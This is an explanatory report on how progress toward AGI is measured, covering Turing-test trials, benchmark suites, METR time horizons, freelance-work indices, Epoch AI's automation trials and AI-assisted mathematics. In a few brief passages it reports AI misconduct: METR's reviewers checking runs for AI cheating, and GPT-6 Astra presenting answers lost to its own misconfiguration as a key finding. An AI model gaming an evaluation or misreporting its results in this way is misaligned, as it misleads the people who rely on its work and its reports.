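In the first case, a pass makes it more likely than not that the system is general, while in the second it hardly changes that probability. In 1990 it was reasonable to expect something like the first case, because no narrow program could hold a good conversation on whatever subject the judge chose. The results since 2023 make the second more plausible, at least for short tests with untrained judges.

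The 70% in the example is the share of non-general systems that would pass, which is a different measure from GPT-4.5's score of 73%, the share of games in which judges picked the model. Jones and Bergen's trials suggest that the share of systems that would pass is high among recent language models with a good persona, if these models are not general. All three models that they tested with a persona in three-party games passed.

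Discovering that the Turing test is weak undermines a pass as a sign that AGI has arrived or is about to, but it is not evidence that AGI is far away. In the example, the discovery reduces the probability after a pass from 67% to 12.5%, which is still slightly above the initial 10%. An argument that AGI is distant needs evidence about what AI systems cannot do.

### Whether the systems that passed are general

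This reasoning assumes that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 are not general, which some people dispute. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that even the language models of 2023 had the most important parts of AGI. If they are right, GPT-4.5's pass was a correct result and not evidence that the test is too easy.

The dispute makes no difference for the weakest versions of the test. Nobody thinks PARRY or Eugene Goostman had general intelligence. The tiny Llama model that Rahimov and colleagues used is not a serious candidate for it either, yet 23 of 41 judges took the model for a human after a two-minute chat. Only 9 of 31 did in the harder test. So a two-minute chat with a single partner is too easy, and making the test harder helps.

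The three-party trials show that the Turing test is an unreliable measure of generality, whether or not GPT-4.5 was general. GPT-4.5 passed with the persona prompt, but the undergraduates identified the same model as the machine when it had no persona prompt. The test therefore either failed a general system because of its instructions or passed a system that was not general. Deciding which requires other evidence, such as GPT-4.5's performance across a wide range of tasks.

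## Benchmarks: tests of breadth, difficulty and length of task

Benchmarks test a system's abilities more directly than a short chat does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can compare AI systems with one another and with people. Some benchmarks test how many kinds of ability a system has, some test how hard a problem it can solve, and a newer kind tests how long a task it can finish.

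### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", a somewhat higher standard than the median person in DeepMind's definition. To make this measurable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory and counts each for 10% of an "AGI score", where 100% means AGI.

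| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information during a task | 2 | 4 |
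| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The fixed list is a strength. As Aguilera Briones points out, psychologists settled on the ten abilities before anyone used them to argue about AI, so nobody can quietly shorten the list after seeing where a system does well. He also notes that the definition does not require a system to act autonomously, but leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

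Both models are now old, and their totals are no guide to the systems of late 2026. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases, and a straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, so a straight line through those scores stays at zero. Neither line is a good forecast, since one new method could raise the memory score quickly, but they show that the total can rise while the ability that most needs to improve does not.

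Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90%, although it could not learn a job. He adds that many models make up for the lack of lasting memory with very large context windows (the text a model can take into account at once) or by looking things up in outside storage. Whether this should count as memory depends partly on how well it works in practice. The missing ability hardly matters if an AI assistant with a file of notes can do whatever a colleague with a good memory can do, but it matters a lot if the assistant has to reread thousands of pages to recover what the colleague already knows.

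*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average with a measure that penalises uneven profiles. A simple version is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 then gets 0% because its memory score is zero. If that score rose to 1% of the maximum, the geometric mean would jump to 39%. This alternative can therefore be as misleading as the average, and it seems better to look at all ten scores than to argue about how to combine them.

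Even a perfect score would be little evidence of superintelligence, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure what educated individuals can usually do and exclude the combined knowledge of all such people. A system that barely met this standard would score 100%, and so would one far beyond every expert.

### ARC-AGI and unfamiliar problems

François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series with his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". He argued that a high score on a familiar kind of task may only reflect a lot of practice, and that intelligence is better understood as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His puzzles therefore require almost no knowledge. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with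 yellow.

Language models did badly at these puzzles for five years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the organisers' cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet said at the time that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. The organisers released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Ordinary people could solve the new puzzles, but the best models at first scored only a few per cent. Less than a year later, Google reported that its Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on the harder set.

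ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the controls and the goal. Leading models scored below 1% at launch. This was good evidence of a weakness, but scores on the previous version rose quickly, so the weakness may not last.

The designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more. This is a stricter standard than matching typical human performance on most tasks, because a system would fail it if even one family of such puzzles remained hard for it. The standard also doesn't measure how far a system might exceed humans on other tasks.

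### One scale for many tests

No single test stays useful for long, so the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, which is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then:

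score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values that best fit all the published scores at once. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1 (invented figures). A model with a capability of 130 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 174 should score 92%. Models can take different sets of tests, as long as the sets overlap enough to link them. This lets Epoch put models from different years on one scale, even though the early benchmarks are far too easy for recent models. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, and Epoch set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

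According to the November 2026 Epoch Brief, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, five points above the previous best, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch had estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 167 or 168 by November 2026, so the record came roughly half a year early.

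This is strong evidence that AI is improving quickly and has not recently slowed down. It is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because no point on the scale corresponds to AGI. The method also gives each model a single capability score, which hides the unevenness in its abilities that people disagree about. The improvement may also be uneven across fields. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI progress, the three measures that showed it were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and it is therefore easy to train a model by rewarding correct ones.

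### How METR measures length of task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure in March 2025 that is easier to interpret. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes half the time. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the procedure, which has four main steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
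2. The AI system, equipped with tools for running code, attempts each task six times.
3. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so each doubling in length reduces the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose a system has a two-hour horizon and each doubling divides its odds by about 2.7. It would succeed at 73% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be about 46 minutes.

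A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human professionals about two hours, though people often misread it as the time the AI spends working. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The professionals have none of the background that a regular employee would have, so the comparison is with somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes another problem, than like a thousand one-hour problems, which a manager could divide among a thousand people.

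The first version of the data showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth then sped up. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she considered that forecast much too conservative.

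However, the test was becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly every task, leaving few long ones to distinguish it from a better model. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it put at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The lengths of the longest tasks were also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

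Two outside statistical checks suggest that the trend is real but the individual figures are rough. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. METR may also have given its harder tasks to its better professionals, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the true horizon has grown faster than the chart suggests.

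Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the length of task AI could complete from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted across the range from two to 30 minutes may exaggerate how fast AI was improving at the time. Recent growth is beyond that range, so this effect does not account for it.

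### Why capabilities became harder to measure in November 2026

In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is about the level to which Cotra had given a one-in-five chance.

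Models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier.

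Measurement is getting harder for two reasons. Long tasks are expensive to calibrate, so most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Tasks that need judgement have no answer key, so experts must mark every attempt by hand. METR has only a few such tasks, marked by a few people, which is too little data for a trend line like the one for software. This gap matters because choosing a research direction or noticing that an experiment is pointless is the sort of ability that separates AI that helps researchers from a superhuman AI researcher.

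METR's standard tasks are also cleaner than real work because they come with complete instructions and a program can score them. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result and not just whether it passed the tests. Code that passes every test can still be too badly organised to be worth keeping. Benchmarks built from paid work, such as the Remote Labor Index, try to avoid this problem.

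The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks the gap between benchmark results and workplace use is enormous. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure of about 16 minutes and 41 times as long as Google's figure of about 9 minutes. He also says OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks imply.

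He is right that the benchmark figures should not be read as descriptions of office work, but the exact ratios deserve some caution. The benchmark horizons were converted from ECI scores rather than measured, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If a quarter of employees' requests are impossible or too vague for anybody to carry out, no AI system could reach 80% at any length.

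### A worked extrapolation

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often people post the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. To get from the chart to a date for AGI, one needs a starting horizon, a doubling time, and a horizon that is supposed to mark AGI:

months until AGI = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, it would have to grow 50-fold, or double 5.6 times, to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 20 months. The table shows the same calculation for other thresholds and for the older doubling time.

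| Horizon taken to mark AGI | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | mid-2029 | early 2032 |

The dates span nearly five years, although every cell uses the same data. They depend more on the growth rate than on the starting point. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter, every date in the faster column would be about four months later. If it were 41 times shorter, as in Naam's comparison with Google, the delay would be about 19 months at the faster rate or about three years at the slower one. Naam's claim that real work follows a slower trend is therefore more serious than the comparison with Google.

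In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An automated coder is AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. His median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At four months per doubling, lowering the threshold accounts for about six months of that change, and he based the new threshold on judgement rather than measurement.

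No experiment has established which horizon marks AGI. There are arguments for a threshold of one month, because most jobs are chains of shorter tasks, and for one of several years, because an experienced employee draws on everything learned since the first day. A more basic problem is that the horizon in the table is for software and closely related work, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. AGI would have to do well at most of the things people do, including many that AI does far less well than programming. The table is therefore more informative about AI that automates programming, and so about the research-first route to superintelligence, than about AGI.

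### Has AI already passed the threshold?

In February 2026 *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. They argue that general intelligence means sufficient breadth and depth of ability, and that it does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike mind, which no person has all of either.

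Chen and his colleagues sort their evidence into three grades. The lowest covers what one would expect of somebody with a basic education, such as holding a conversation. The second is expert performance, including medal-level results in mathematical olympiads and useful help with research. They hold that language models have reached both. The highest is superhuman achievement, such as revolutionary discoveries across many fields, which they consider unnecessary because hardly any human would qualify. They think it is a double standard to demand more of machines, because people infer intelligence in one another from this kind of behaviour.

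Critics deny that good performance on benchmarks shows intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models imitate the statistical patterns of intelligent answers without the reliable understanding that produces such answers in people. This objection is hard to test unless it predicts failures. Some models do solve hard problems and then fail on trivial variations of them. Those failures are themselves evidence, but newer models have often solved the particular examples.

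A more concrete objection is that GPT-5 in 2025 had no ability to store new long-term memories, when measured against the ten-ability definition that Marcus helped to write. Chen and his colleagues could reply that some people have the same deficit. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet he conversed normally and did well on intelligence tests. It would be odd to deny that he was generally intelligent, but he could not live independently or learn an ordinary job. So someone can have general intelligence in one reasonable sense and still be unable to do much of what a typical person does.

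The dispute seems to depend mainly on how AGI is defined. If AGI is a kind of mind, the breadth of what models already do is strong evidence for it, and a few gaps are not decisive. If AGI is the capacity to do most of what people do, each gap matters in proportion to the number of tasks that require the missing ability, and a great many tasks require long-term learning. The comment makes a reasonable case for AGI under the first definition but does not establish it under the second. It does not support a claim that superintelligence is near under either definition, since it explicitly sets aside the highest grade of evidence.

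### Contamination and saturation

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability if the answers were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where benchmark questions and solutions are often posted and discussed. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Keeping the tasks secret helps, which is one reason METR withholds some of its own, but outsiders then cannot check the quality of those tasks.

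SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that a set of tests passes. It was a standard measure of AI programming for about a year and a half. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which is known as contamination, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a small difference between two high scores may not reflect a difference in programming ability.

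Another problem is saturation, when the best models answer nearly every question that has a valid answer and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Even if one model could solve problems ten times as hard as another could, both might score 95%. Scores then level off because the test has no harder questions, and people sometimes mistake this for a slowdown in AI.

The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, but this is becoming impractical because human performance is slower and more expensive to measure on longer tasks. Timing two people on each of 50 week-long tasks takes 4,000 hours, or about two working years. For 50 year-long tasks, it would take a hundred working years, and the first results would arrive after a year. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the AI horizon would have doubled three times by then.

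### Where human answers stop being a standard

None of these benchmarks defines a threshold for superintelligence. The highest ten-ability score represents the level of an educated adult, and ARC-AGI is limited to puzzles that ordinary people can solve. The ECI has no upper limit, but it is calculated from benchmarks that do. If models scored close to 100% on all of them, those scores would be about equally consistent with any capability above a certain level. Time horizons are based on how long tasks take humans, so they can't be measured using tasks that no human can finish.

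Expert marking also becomes less reliable when a system's ability exceeds the experts' own. If an AI system proposed a new economic policy and a panel of leading economists preferred a policy of their own, the system might be wrong, or it might have noticed something the panel missed. The panel's verdict would not show which, and the results of trying the policy might take decades to interpret.

In some cases, however, people can check an answer they could not have found. Computers can verify a formal proof line by line, no matter how original it is, so an AI system that settles a conjecture that defeated generations of mathematicians has clearly done something beyond them. Games provide another standard because the rules decide who has won. Chess engines have long been too strong to measure against human opponents, so programmers now rate them by playing them against each other.

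These exceptions can establish superhuman ability in one domain at a time, but superintelligence requires it in virtually all domains. Most of those, including management, diplomacy and choosing what to research, have neither a proof checker nor a final score. METR has also found AI weakest and hardest to measure in these domains. A developer could therefore have convincing evidence that a system was superhuman at mathematics and programming, but very little evidence for or against its being a superintelligence.

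## Observation: how AI performs in paid work and in research

Benchmarks test judgement poorly, so some researchers have given AI systems work that people needed done and asked human evaluators whether a client or employer would accept the result.

### Freelance projects

The most systematic test of this kind is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses 240 projects, mostly collected from freelancers on Upwork. Each consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work a professional delivered. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

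An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional and has to produce the finished work. Three people independently judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass by majority verdict.

At launch in October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mainly on cheaper projects. The judges found 46% of all the agents' submissions to be of poor quality, 36% incomplete and 18% corrupted, with some having several faults. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. The few successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

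Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.17%. That remained the record until July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to Import AI (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
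| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score rose by about 14 points in the first nine months and 25 in the next four. In the summer, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* already described AI performance on economically valuable work as accelerating. However, much of the latest rise comes from one model. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each score only about 21%.

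The judging may also have become less reliable as the work improved. At launch, judges agreed with each other 94% of the time, but agreement was easy when nearly every submission failed. They spent an average of 11 minutes on each evaluation, which is enough to notice that a video is only eight seconds long but might not be enough to find a subtle mistake in a building plan. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI produced more complex work, and suggested using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

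The 41.3% score compares Fable 5.2 with a professional in each field, which is a much more demanding test of AGI than a comparison with a typical person. Most people could not do any of the architecture or animation projects, and probably nobody could do two-fifths of the projects across all 23 kinds of work. Fable 5.2's failure on the other 59% is therefore not evidence that it is less capable than the median human.

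However, the index does not test whether AI can learn one of these trades and then do it for years, as a typical person could. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, teamwork, projects that require dealing with the client, and projects whose results take time to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expected AI that improves on the index to also become more useful in practice. But they thought its tasks were so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions.

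### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has run a test that is closer to hiring an AI system. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, published in October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks like those its staff do, in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

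Epoch graded the results against the standards it expects of human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may meet the easy requirements first. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

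In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported a second round in November, again with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the ECI.

The finding that no model succeeded on "any task" is less absolute than it sounds, because Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If evaluators remove each task once AI can do it, AI will always fail the tasks that remain. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are also a small sample of office work.

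The specific mistakes are more informative than the totals. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. In the November round, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

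In most of these cases, the model did not detect that its work was inadequate. Mazeika and colleagues had found the same weakness a year earlier, attributing many of the freelance failures to agents' inability to check their work and fix mistakes. The newer models make far fewer crude errors, such as empty files, so the weakness now shows up mostly in tasks where quality is a matter of judgement.

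### Results beyond human achievement

AI has solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. A year earlier, its results were much more modest. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

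Nobody could say that of the main results of 2026:

- **Unit distances.** In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős considered how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May, an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.
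- **The Jacobian conjecture.** This concerns maps built from polynomials, and states that a map which passes a simple test at every point can always be reversed by another polynomial map. By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.
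- **3SUM and shortest paths.** The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could be substantially faster than about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network takes about n³. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions, reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

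The improvement to 3SUM has no practical use, because n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n² for a list of a million numbers. It matters because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems, such as comparing two tree-shaped structures, could not have much faster solutions either. Those arguments no longer work. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

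The AI's contribution can be harder to separate from that of people. OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations in September. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted related results only hours earlier. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been following a line of research that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof had been circulating among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. People had already found a promising approach to the problem, whoever deserves the credit.

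### How AI and people proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, whose inputs one can picture as points on a plane. Riemann thought that, apart from a regular series of easy cases, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single vertical line. The positions of these zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out.

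In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It did not succeed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved".

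About three months later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof. According to Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Alpöge wrote that he had discovered it "working with Claude", so this was a collaboration rather than the work of an AI system alone. Instead of a conventional paper, he released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

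People can know that the proof is correct without reading all of it, because Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions and from earlier steps. The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians reported that they had run the proof through several checking programs, and all of them accepted it. People still have to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is only a few lines long.

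Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they do not yet understand why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A human mathematician who finds a proof can normally explain its main idea. There may be no short explanation in this case, but the outcome also resembles Epoch's finding that models have trouble identifying what matters most in their results.

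This is the best evidence so far of AI ability near the level required for superintelligence, though only in one domain. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but never as a coordinated group like the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' standard. Even so, comparing AI's performance with that standard is no longer far-fetched.

The proof shows that AI can help solve a problem of this difficulty, but not how often it can do so or how much it can do alone. A leading mathematician took part, and he and Claude together may be able to do much more than Claude can alone. Companies also tend to announce their successes. The August attempt became public because it produced something valuable on the way, and outsiders do not know how many other attempts produced nothing.

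### Judging which research is worth doing

Proving a theorem is a different skill from deciding which question to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the second skill by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' verdicts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower.

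These scores are imprecise because the test had only 92 pairs. Someone guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20. The best model in August was therefore barely distinguishable from a guesser, and a score slightly below 50% does not show that a model prefers bad research. The November results do not show that models got worse, but they give no sign of improvement.

Current models probably judge research badly, at least when nobody can quickly test whether an idea works. A model with better judgement than the experts would also disagree with them sometimes, and so could score low, but that explanation is unlikely here. Epoch's staff could point to obvious faults in the models' research, such as treating missing answers as a discovery, and the same models preferred their own work to better work by people.

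This matters for the research-first route to superintelligence because an AI that picked proposals almost at random would not be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), however well it proved theorems. A company could still use it to carry out people's ideas.

### Physical tasks

Physical work is harder to assess because far fewer tests of it exist, and the Remote Labor Index excludes it. Robots succeed at household tasks only 12% of the time. These tasks are difficult because every home is different and a robot has to handle objects it has never seen.

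*AI agent closes the lab loop with a gene therapy* (Linford, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 chose one of 19 candidate gene therapies for a mouse with epilepsy. The agent calculated where in the brain the treatment should go and used laboratory equipment to inject it into the live animal. It stopped when the equipment reported an error.

This was one operation on one mouse, with equipment built for precise injections. The agent had to make decisions, calculate a position and issue commands, which is much easier than using a pair of hands in an unfamiliar kitchen. The operation is therefore little evidence that AI is close to matching people at physical work in general.

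It is more relevant to research, because AI that could operate specialised equipment could run some experiments without waiting for a technician. That would reduce one of the delays that might slow an intelligence explosion, though biological processes, such as a mouse's recovery, would still take as long as before.

### Does success in mathematics mean that generality is close?

Epoch's November results, published on the 17th, showed that the best public models could not do any of its tasks to an employee's standard. On the 20th, Alpöge announced his proof, which settled the most famous problem in mathematics with AI's help.

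One interpretation is that superhuman ability is arriving without generality. AI's greatest successes are in fields where a computer can check the answer. A system working on a proof can make many mistakes and discard each one that the checker rejects. No program can reliably detect a cluttered chart or a dull research question. On this view, AI may prove more famous theorems while its work elsewhere remains mediocre, so these proofs are weak evidence that AGI, or superintelligence in the full sense, is near.

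This interpretation fits the pattern of successes and failures well, but the systems involved are not narrow in the way AlphaFold is. Claude models have helped prove theorems, designed jewellery for freelance clients and operated on a mouse. Their abilities are broad but uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". The weaknesses of these systems could be the last obstacles to generality, or they could last for many years.

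The opposite interpretation is that the weaknesses are disappearing so fast that the distinction will soon stop mattering. Fable 5.2 passes about 16 times as many freelance projects as the best agent did 13 months earlier. The top score in Epoch's trial rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, if the two rounds are comparable. Mantell and Stewart write that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of games at its basic level. If AI improves at ordinary work at this rate, it could match professionals at most computer-based tasks within a year or two.

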